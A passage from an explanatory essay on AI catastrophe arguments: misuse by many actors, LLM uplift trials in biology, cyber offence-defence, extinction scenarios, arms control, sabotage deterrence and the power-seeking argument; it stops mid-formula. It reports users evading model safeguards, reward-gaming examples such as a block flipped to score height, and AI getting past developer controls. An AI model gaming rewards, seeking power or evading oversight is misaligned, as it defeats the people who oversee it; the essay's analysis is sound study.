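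Bostrom also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes and warned against relying too heavily on governance. That reply has some force because Bostrom's general remedy, real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, could help a tyranny make itself permanent.

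### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom says the danger from easy nukes "almost follows from the law of large numbers". Suppose that N people have a destructive ability and that each attacks in a given year with probability p. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, so if their decisions are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attack that year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

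Suppose each person capable of an attack independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying one out in a given year. With 1,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 9.5%. With 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 it is 99.995%. The risk rises because more people are capable of an attack, even though each of them is no more likely to commit one.

The risk depends mostly on the expected number of attacks per year, which is N, the number of people able to carry one out, multiplied by p, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Nobody has a good estimate of p. It cannot be one in 10,000 for people in general, since that would mean some 800,000 attempts at mass destruction every year. If p were one in a billion, a million capable people would produce an attack about once in a thousand years, while eight billion would produce about eight a year. The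 argument is therefore very strong if everyone has the ability and quite weak if only a million people do, unless those people are unusually dangerous.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a study of how insurers' methods could apply to AI, discusses an idea from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. At present, few of the people who are able to make a biological weapon want to make one. A virologist has spent years in a profession devoted to health, has colleagues who would notice strange behaviour, and has a lot to lose. If AI supplied the skill, people without these restraints could acquire it. For example, if 1,000 experts each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of an attack that year would be about 1%. Adding 10,000 newcomers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, would multiply the number of capable people by 11 and raise the chance of an attack to about 64%.

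The value of p also changes over time, because attackers copy one another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in just the first half of 2023. Bostrom expects nuclear attacks to be copied too, since the first would give everyone the idea. A large attack would also lead to arrests and new restrictions, which would lower p again.

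Copying also breaks the assumption of independence. If nobody wants to attack in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth some war or movement raises everyone's probability of attacking to 1 in 1,000, the average is still 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 capable people, though, the chance of at least one attack in any given year is only about 10%, whereas the simple formula gave near certainty. The bad year brings around a hundred attacks. Correlation therefore makes quiet years more common and bad years worse, which may be more dangerous if hospitals and police can cope with a few attacks but not with a hundred.

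### What has to happen after an attempt

All these figures concern attempts. An attempt leads to existential catastrophe only if it works, the harm is very large, and humanity fails to recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lays out such paths step by step. In its account of biological weapons, a model's capability is only the initial hazard. Someone must still release an agent, and the release must cause mass deaths.

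In the table below, p stays at 1 in 10,000, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, one successful attack in a hundred is catastrophic, and one catastrophe in a hundred is existential. These fractions are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates.

| People with the ability | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Chance of an existential catastrophe in a year |
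|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Even when an attempt is almost certain, as in the bottom row, the chance of an existential catastrophe is one in 100,000 per year, or about 0.1% over a century. The chance of a catastrophe over the same century is nearly 10%. These results depend heavily on the invented fractions. If each fraction were one in ten, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe in the bottom row would be about 1%, a thousand times higher. People who agree about access and motive can therefore reach very different estimates of existential risk.

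AI may change what fraction of people attempt attacks and what fraction succeed, as well as how many people have access. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* splits the danger from terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of what follows. It finds that help with planning could raise the first two, but that severity stays limited because there are still major barriers to carrying out an attack. Its least confident conclusion is about AI that coordinates whole groups, which might raise all three but has no historical precedent.

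Attackers' successes can also be correlated. If thousands of would-be attackers rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake for all of them, they all fail. A better model could then remove that obstacle for everyone at once, so past failures are less reassuring than they seem.

### Trials with novices in biology

The first premise is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure uplift directly. In early 2024, two such tests found no significant uplift. In one, RAND, an American research organisation, compared the quality of biological attack plans by 15 teams, some using a large language model (LLM) and the internet and others using the internet alone. In the other, Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts. Both tests used models that are no longer considered advanced. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists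 both results, along with a later trial in which participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked either with or without LLMs throughout. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants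 reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The largest public trial to test work in a real laboratory, rather than answers to questions, gave a far less dramatic result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and no laboratory training beyond safety, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The LLMs ran without their developers' safety filters.

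Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. LLM users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and finished that task about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the team pooled all the data after the trial, it estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore probably rules out a large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't establish whether they provide a modest benefit or none.

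The two trials used models of the same generation, so the gap between their results comes mostly from the kind of work. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and LLM users lost confidence in the models over the weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes from the evidence that uplift is much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

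Five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but their success shows that some novices can do the work unaided. A report of novices succeeding with AI therefore does not by itself establish uplift. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Writing a plan is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured than to what Hong and colleagues measured.

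Tests of newer models have been smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with the help of either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. Assessors checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work. The study was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. It compared Beam with Kimi K3 rather than with the internet alone, so a small difference between the models would not rule out a large uplift from both.

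How reassuring the laboratory trial is depends partly on the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and can't easily write down. Many analysts regard it as the main barrier for novices. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues that it is overrated and cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult procedures from written sources. It is weaker evidence about biology, where living material dies, mutates or gets contaminated. We also can't infer much from one success about how many others tried and gave up.

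The trials may be testing the wrong people. A graduate student who already knows how to grow cells might gain more from AI than someone with no laboratory experience, and would need less help to become dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes CRISPR-GPT, a system that supported junior researchers in successful gene-editing experiments. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test that major AI companies use, found that leading models match or exceed experts at tasks combining biology with software, though the comparison included only a small number of experts. In one test, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to complete a routine procedure. If machines take over the manual work, the gap between computer tasks and laboratory tasks will narrow. There are far fewer partly trained biologists than members of the public, but the argument doesn't depend on there being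 many attackers if a single attack can be extremely destructive.

Better laboratory skills increase the risk only if they lead to more attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that other obstacles would remain even if most of the skill barrier were removed.

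### Who would misuse AI

The second premise, that some people will attack, is easy to accept in its weak form, since armed groups already use AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher on extremism, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its fighting and daily operations (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). But using AI in an insurgency is different from wanting to kill everyone, and most terrorists have political aims that require surviving supporters. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses and calls the likely overall effect "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

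The companies' own monitoring suggests that the people seeking dangerous help are professionals. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic said the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of serious research by people linked to hostile states who routinely evade its access controls. Such people are few and well trained, which fits poorly with the idea of millions of newly empowered amateurs. Anthropic also admitted that intent is difficult to judge, because a sophisticated user can hide it. Companies detect clumsy users more easily than careful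 ones, so five cases is a minimum.

The same article describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will raise it within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would make it easier for less skilled groups and states to develop one. The survey shows how widespread this worry is among people who work on security, but the respondents had no more data on p than anyone else.

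Wide access can also do harm through accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues that AI will draw more people into ambitious biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that lack safety training. Laboratory accidents are far more common than attacks and usually much less serious. In the formula, accidents add a second probability for each person, which applies to the well-meaning majority as much as to the apocalyptic residual. An accident is presumably much less likely than an attack to be existential, since nobody designs an accident to spread as widely as possible.

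*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, starts from the premise that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has already happened and works back to the choices by developers, distributors and governments that might have contributed. It concludes with nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Unlike many claims about the future in this debate, the predictions are specific enough that a real attack could prove them wrong.

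### Software, and whether defence can keep up

In cybersecurity, the first premise has become much harder to deny. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had reported that the best systems it had tested could complete software tasks that would take a human expert more than an hour. In 2026, OpenAI's Astra and Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit flaws unaided, went further. This evidence measures what the models can do, whereas the biology trials measured what novices could achieve with them. That difference matters less for software, because a model that finds a flaw and writes the code to exploit it leaves the user with hardly any hands-on work.

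Whether the attacks succeed depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. In "How does the offense-defense balance scale?" (2019), the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that this balance can change as both sides invest more. In some contests, investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not yet found and repaired. If each side finds 10%, attackers can use about 9 flaws. At 50% they can use about 25, so better tools on both sides have made things worse. The number falls back to about 9 at 90% and to about 1 at 99%,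 because a defender who searches thoroughly enough finds nearly everything an attacker could find. If both sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender further.

The middle of this path is the dangerous part, and restricted release is a way to get through it faster. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, and held it back from general release, so that they could find and repair flaws first. In the example, if defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, only one usable flaw remains. OpenAI restricted Astra for similar reasons. Defenders keep their head start only until attackers get a comparable model, which will happen sooner if somebody publishes the weights of one.

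The example also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. A company may write a patch within days, while a hospital takes months to install it because its scanners have to keep running. Some old devices can never be patched. New software also brings new flaws, so the total does not stay at 100. Better tools for defenders therefore help only those who can act on the results, and attackers can concentrate on everyone else.

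Biology is less favourable to the defender than software is. A vaccine protects people somewhat as a patch protects software, but nobody can deliver one to eight billion people overnight. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was extraordinarily fast, and by then the virus had spread around the world. Better AI may not shorten the time needed for safety testing. Some defences, such as clean indoor air, masks and early detection, work against many germs, so governments can prepare them without knowing which disease is coming. It also helps defenders that a pathogen has to survive, spread and escape notice, whereas an attacker's program can be copied perfectly.

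AI has most clearly increased attackers' abilities in software, where defenders can repair the damage and few attacks kill anyone directly. A cyberattack that blacked out several countries for weeks would kill people and might well be catastrophic, but it is hard to see how it could cause extinction without starting something else, such as a war. Biological attacks could cause mass death much more directly, but the evidence that AI makes novices dangerous is weaker in biology. Progress in cyberattacks therefore does not show that the whole argument is sound, because that would mean taking the first premise from software and the fourth from biology.

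### From catastrophe to extinction

A RAND team examined the fourth premise in a 2025 report on extinction risk from AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

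Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely not kill everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But it judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone exposed. The attacker's remaining obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood what was happening.

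The third scenario was geoengineering used as a weapon. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. A project of that size would need factories, shipping and a way to avoid international monitoring.

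The team thinks none of these outcomes could happen by accident. An AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep working after the people who maintained it were gone. The last requirement most weakens the many-actors argument. A terrorist group that released a disease would be among its victims and could not then hunt down the survivors on remote islands. Extinction through misuse therefore seems to require either a weapon that kills everyone without further help or an AI system that continues the killing by itself. The second case is as much loss of control as misuse, and it doesn't require millions of people to have access.

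The team set collapse aside, so its findings don't cover every existential catastrophe. If 800,000 people survived in scattered groups with no working industry, humanity might never rebuild. The many-actors argument is stronger here than it is for extinction, because repeated attacks could keep interrupting a recovery, as in Bostrom's story of easy nukes. But the nukes in that story are made with glass and batteries, which would survive a collapse much better than data centres. Anyone making the argument about AI would still have to explain how attackers could keep their laboratories or AI systems running after everybody else has lost theirs.

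Vermeer concluded that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone, but he rejected shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommended fewer nuclear weapons, controls on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and more research on AI safety. The first three would reduce the danger whether or not AI was involved.

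## State rivalry, loss of control and the limits of the dual-use comparison

The many-actors argument is mostly about attackers outside government. States already have weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the worry is that they might take dangerous risks to keep ahead of one another. According to the argument from rivalry, AI has both economic and military uses, and outsiders cannot easily tell civilian development from military development. A treaty limiting military development would therefore be hard to verify, and a state that complied could not be sure that its rivals were doing the same. On this argument, states race and accept weaker safeguards to avoid falling behind, and the weaker safeguards and mutual suspicion make an existential catastrophe more likely.

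### Why a race might weaken safeguards

Two countries can both choose to rush AI development even if both would be better off being careful. Suppose each can develop AI carefully or hastily, and the winner of the race gets 100 points while the loser gets nothing. Countries that work at the same pace each win half the time, but a hasty country beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each hasty programme also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. These invented numbers give a country the following expected scores.

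| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 50 | 18 |
| Country is hasty | 72 | 40.5 |

Haste scores higher whatever the rival does, so both countries choose it and end up with 40.5 points each when they could have had 50.

The result changes if leaders think the danger is much greater. If each hasty programme had a 50% chance of causing the disaster, haste would score 40 against a careful rival and caution 50. Against a hasty rival, haste would still be slightly better, at 12.5 to 10. Each country would then hold back if it could be sure that the other was doing the same, so verification would help most in this case. The example also treats losing the race as no better than a disaster that ruins everyone, so leaders who would rather lose have more reason for caution than these scores suggest.

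Experts disagree about whether speed itself is the problem. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, and that companies are already doing so. The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long, murky period in which states misjudge one another's progress, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness would be difficult to achieve, because a state that fears losing has good reason to hide what it is doing. Brundage's evidence mostly concerns companies competing for customers, and governments may behave differently.

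Rivalry could also lead to war, with or without an accident. James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike. Nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a large lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could still provoke an attack.

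### When arms control works

Nearly every weapon that states have agreed to limit is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone does not rule out a treaty. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to explain why arms control succeeds or fails. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

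If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. States can usually cope with one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe expect negotiations to fail when states face both, a combination they call the "dead zone".

The history of rockets shows how much the first feature matters. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans therefore asked for inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, so Washington stopped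 demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Satellites became harder to regulate over time. In the 1960s their purposes were fairly obvious from outside, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and businesses came to depend on satellites for many purposes. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration later rejected a comprehensive ban because it could not verify one without inspections that might expose its most sensitive secrets.

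Vaynman and Volpe examined twenty-four technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five ended up in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern satellites and modern biotechnology. Only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The pattern is impressive, but some of the cases are weak evidence. Motor vehicles, for example, count in the theory's favour because no treaty limits them, but it is doubtful any government badly wanted one.

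### Uranium, chemicals and AI

On these two measures, AI differs from nuclear and chemical technology mainly in how widely armies and businesses use it.

| | Nuclear material | Listed chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling military from civilian use | Hard, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | Hard, because industry uses many of the same ingredients | Hard, because the same chips and models serve both |
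| Use in armed forces | Narrow | Narrow | Broad and growing |
| Use in the economy | Narrow, mainly electricity | Very broad | Very broad |
| Outcome | Treaty with intrusive inspections | Treaty with intrusive inspections, limited to protect trade secrets | No verified limits |

A peaceful nuclear programme follows nearly the same path as a weapons programme until the last stage, so the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on international inspectors. States could accept these inspectors because inspecting a uranium plant reveals very little about tanks, aircraft or factories. In 1967 West German officials feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military concern.

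Chemical weapons control is a more encouraging precedent for AI than nuclear control. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists dangerous chemicals and their ingredients, including thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ink but can also be used to make mustard gas. Chemical companies are as much a part of the economy as software companies, and they were still subjected to inspections, although they lobbied to limit what inspectors could see. Armies had only a narrow use for chemical weapons, so visiting a chemical plant exposed few other military secrets. The spread of AI through the armed forces is therefore a greater obstacle to inspection than its spread through business.

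Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. Their study excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so the prediction goes beyond the cases they tested. They say that states have never agreed to limit the excluded technologies, but also that states had little to gain from doing so. If AI could end civilisation, states would have much to gain from limiting it, and the past lack of agreements would be a poorer guide to whether they would agree to limits on AI.

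They suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour, such as attacks, than to limit what others possess. Observers can see the effects of an attack without inspecting anybody's code, but they see a violation only after it has done damage. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but not for a catastrophe from which recovery is impossible.

In the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by requiring watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to get access to government contracts. A government that planned to cheat would presumably leave off the watermark, so the cartel would work better on companies that want to sell openly than on secret programmes.

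### Whether inspectors could count computers

Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium or plutonium that enters a plant with what leaves it, and building a bomb takes at least several kilograms. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), compares AI chips with this material. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

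Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. In a later defence of the strategy, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that frontier development takes billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. The number of chips also limits how fast anyone can train a model. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. It would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and need about 29 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. An inspector who knew the number of chips could rule out a run ten times larger in the same month.

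Knowing how many chips a country has does not reveal how it uses them. The same cluster can train a medical model and then simulate a battle with only a change of software. To tell these uses apart, an inspector has to examine the programs, which may include a bank's records or an intelligence agency's work. Counting chips therefore helps with detection, but verifying a treaty that permits some uses and forbids others again risks disclosing secrets.

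Chip counts also become less informative over time. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs does not fall much from year to year, but better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power required fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, and a cluster of that size would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

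Clusters are therefore most useful to inspectors if states agree to limit the largest training runs, whatever their purpose, and lower the limit as algorithms improve. Inspectors would then no longer have to separate civilian from military work. But such a limit would also stop some valuable civilian research, and protecting such research was a main reason for separating the two. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to help inspect data centres, which might confirm that a project obeys the rules without showing its secrets to a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early research promising. Both sides would have to trust the inspection software, which would be an obvious target for spies.

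### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country seemed close to having superintelligence to itself, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait for a treaty, because they could not trust that country to leave them alone afterwards. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a rival would strike before the project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to respond.

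Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. It might give one country an overwhelming lead, and it might leave nobody in control, because people would supervise very little of the work. They recommend that states discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, begin with milder measures and escalate gradually, and develop verification methods along the way.

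Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that a country loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that others would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. Their reply is a reasonable case for using sabotage to buy time, but it implies that a determined state might not be deterred.

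The critics also question whether rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the strategy assumes. David Abecassis thinks recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Peter Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China seem to be only months apart.

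Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a policy of sabotage gives governments more occasions to act on poor information. Dual use makes mistakes worse. A government that bombs a data centre because it suspects a bid for domination may also cut off hospitals and banks, and its rival would have trouble proving the suspicion wrong.

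Other researchers would rather make the race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the American AI industry resilient to disruption, so that attacking it would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and reassurance along with resilience. These proposals would be useful even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

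### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, held three summits in 2026. Their May talks on AI ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On 25 September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. The White House also said they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, described a more modest result, in which the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI unchanged.

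Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China shortly before the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries had not resolved their disputes over chips and export controls.

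The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

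None of these reported outcomes limits how capable a model may become or how many chips a country may own, or requires countries to test their systems in any particular way. The understanding on military decisions resembles Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour, but outsiders can hardly observe the behaviour it covers, since a missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer decided to launch it. A system for reporting incidents may be more useful, because it needs no inspections and a prompt explanation could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

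### When nobody wants the harm

Rival states fear what the other side will do with AI. Loss of control is a different danger, because the system acts against the purposes of everyone who uses it, including the side that built it. The term "dual-use" describes technology that people can use for good or bad purposes, so evasion of human control fitted awkwardly under that label in Executive Order 14110.

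Policies that limit who can obtain an AI system do not help if the system itself is the danger, and neither does winning the race to build it. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, an uncontrollable AI system gives no power to the country that builds it, or to anyone else. Each state therefore has a reason to keep its own systems under control, even if it expects its rivals to cheat.

Inspectors under a treaty against loss of control would also need to focus on how capable a system is and how well its developer can contain it, rather than on what it is for, because a civilian system could escape as easily as a military one. They would still have to look closely at valuable secrets. The dual-use comparison therefore explains one obstacle to such a treaty reasonably well, though it explains very little about the danger itself.

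Dual use also matters for the abilities a system would need to escape human control. A model that can break into computers to help their owners fix security flaws could use the same skill to get past its developer's controls. The power-seeking argument addresses whether it would try.

### The power-seeking argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a well-known version of this argument in 2021. It concerns AI systems that are powerful and agentic, meaning they make and carry out plans to achieve goals. Such a system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what people intend. Carlsmith gave a probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

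| What would happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
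| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are only judgements, but the list makes it easy to see where people disagree. Two people may both arrive at 1%, one because they think alignment will be easy and the other because they think a rogue system would be easy to stop.

The case for the premises about alignment and power-seeking usually depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as resources and continued operation, help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this idea is too weak to support those premises. Power may be useful for many goals even if most intelligent agents don't pursue it, and those that do may not seek so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future.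 For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but concern for other people and the law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, even with no risk of getting caught.

Thorstad also thinks the familiar examples of misaligned AI fall far short of supporting the argument. One simulated system had to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded based on the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end and let it fall. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. These were simple systems with crude goals. Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

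### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who measure the power a system has in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

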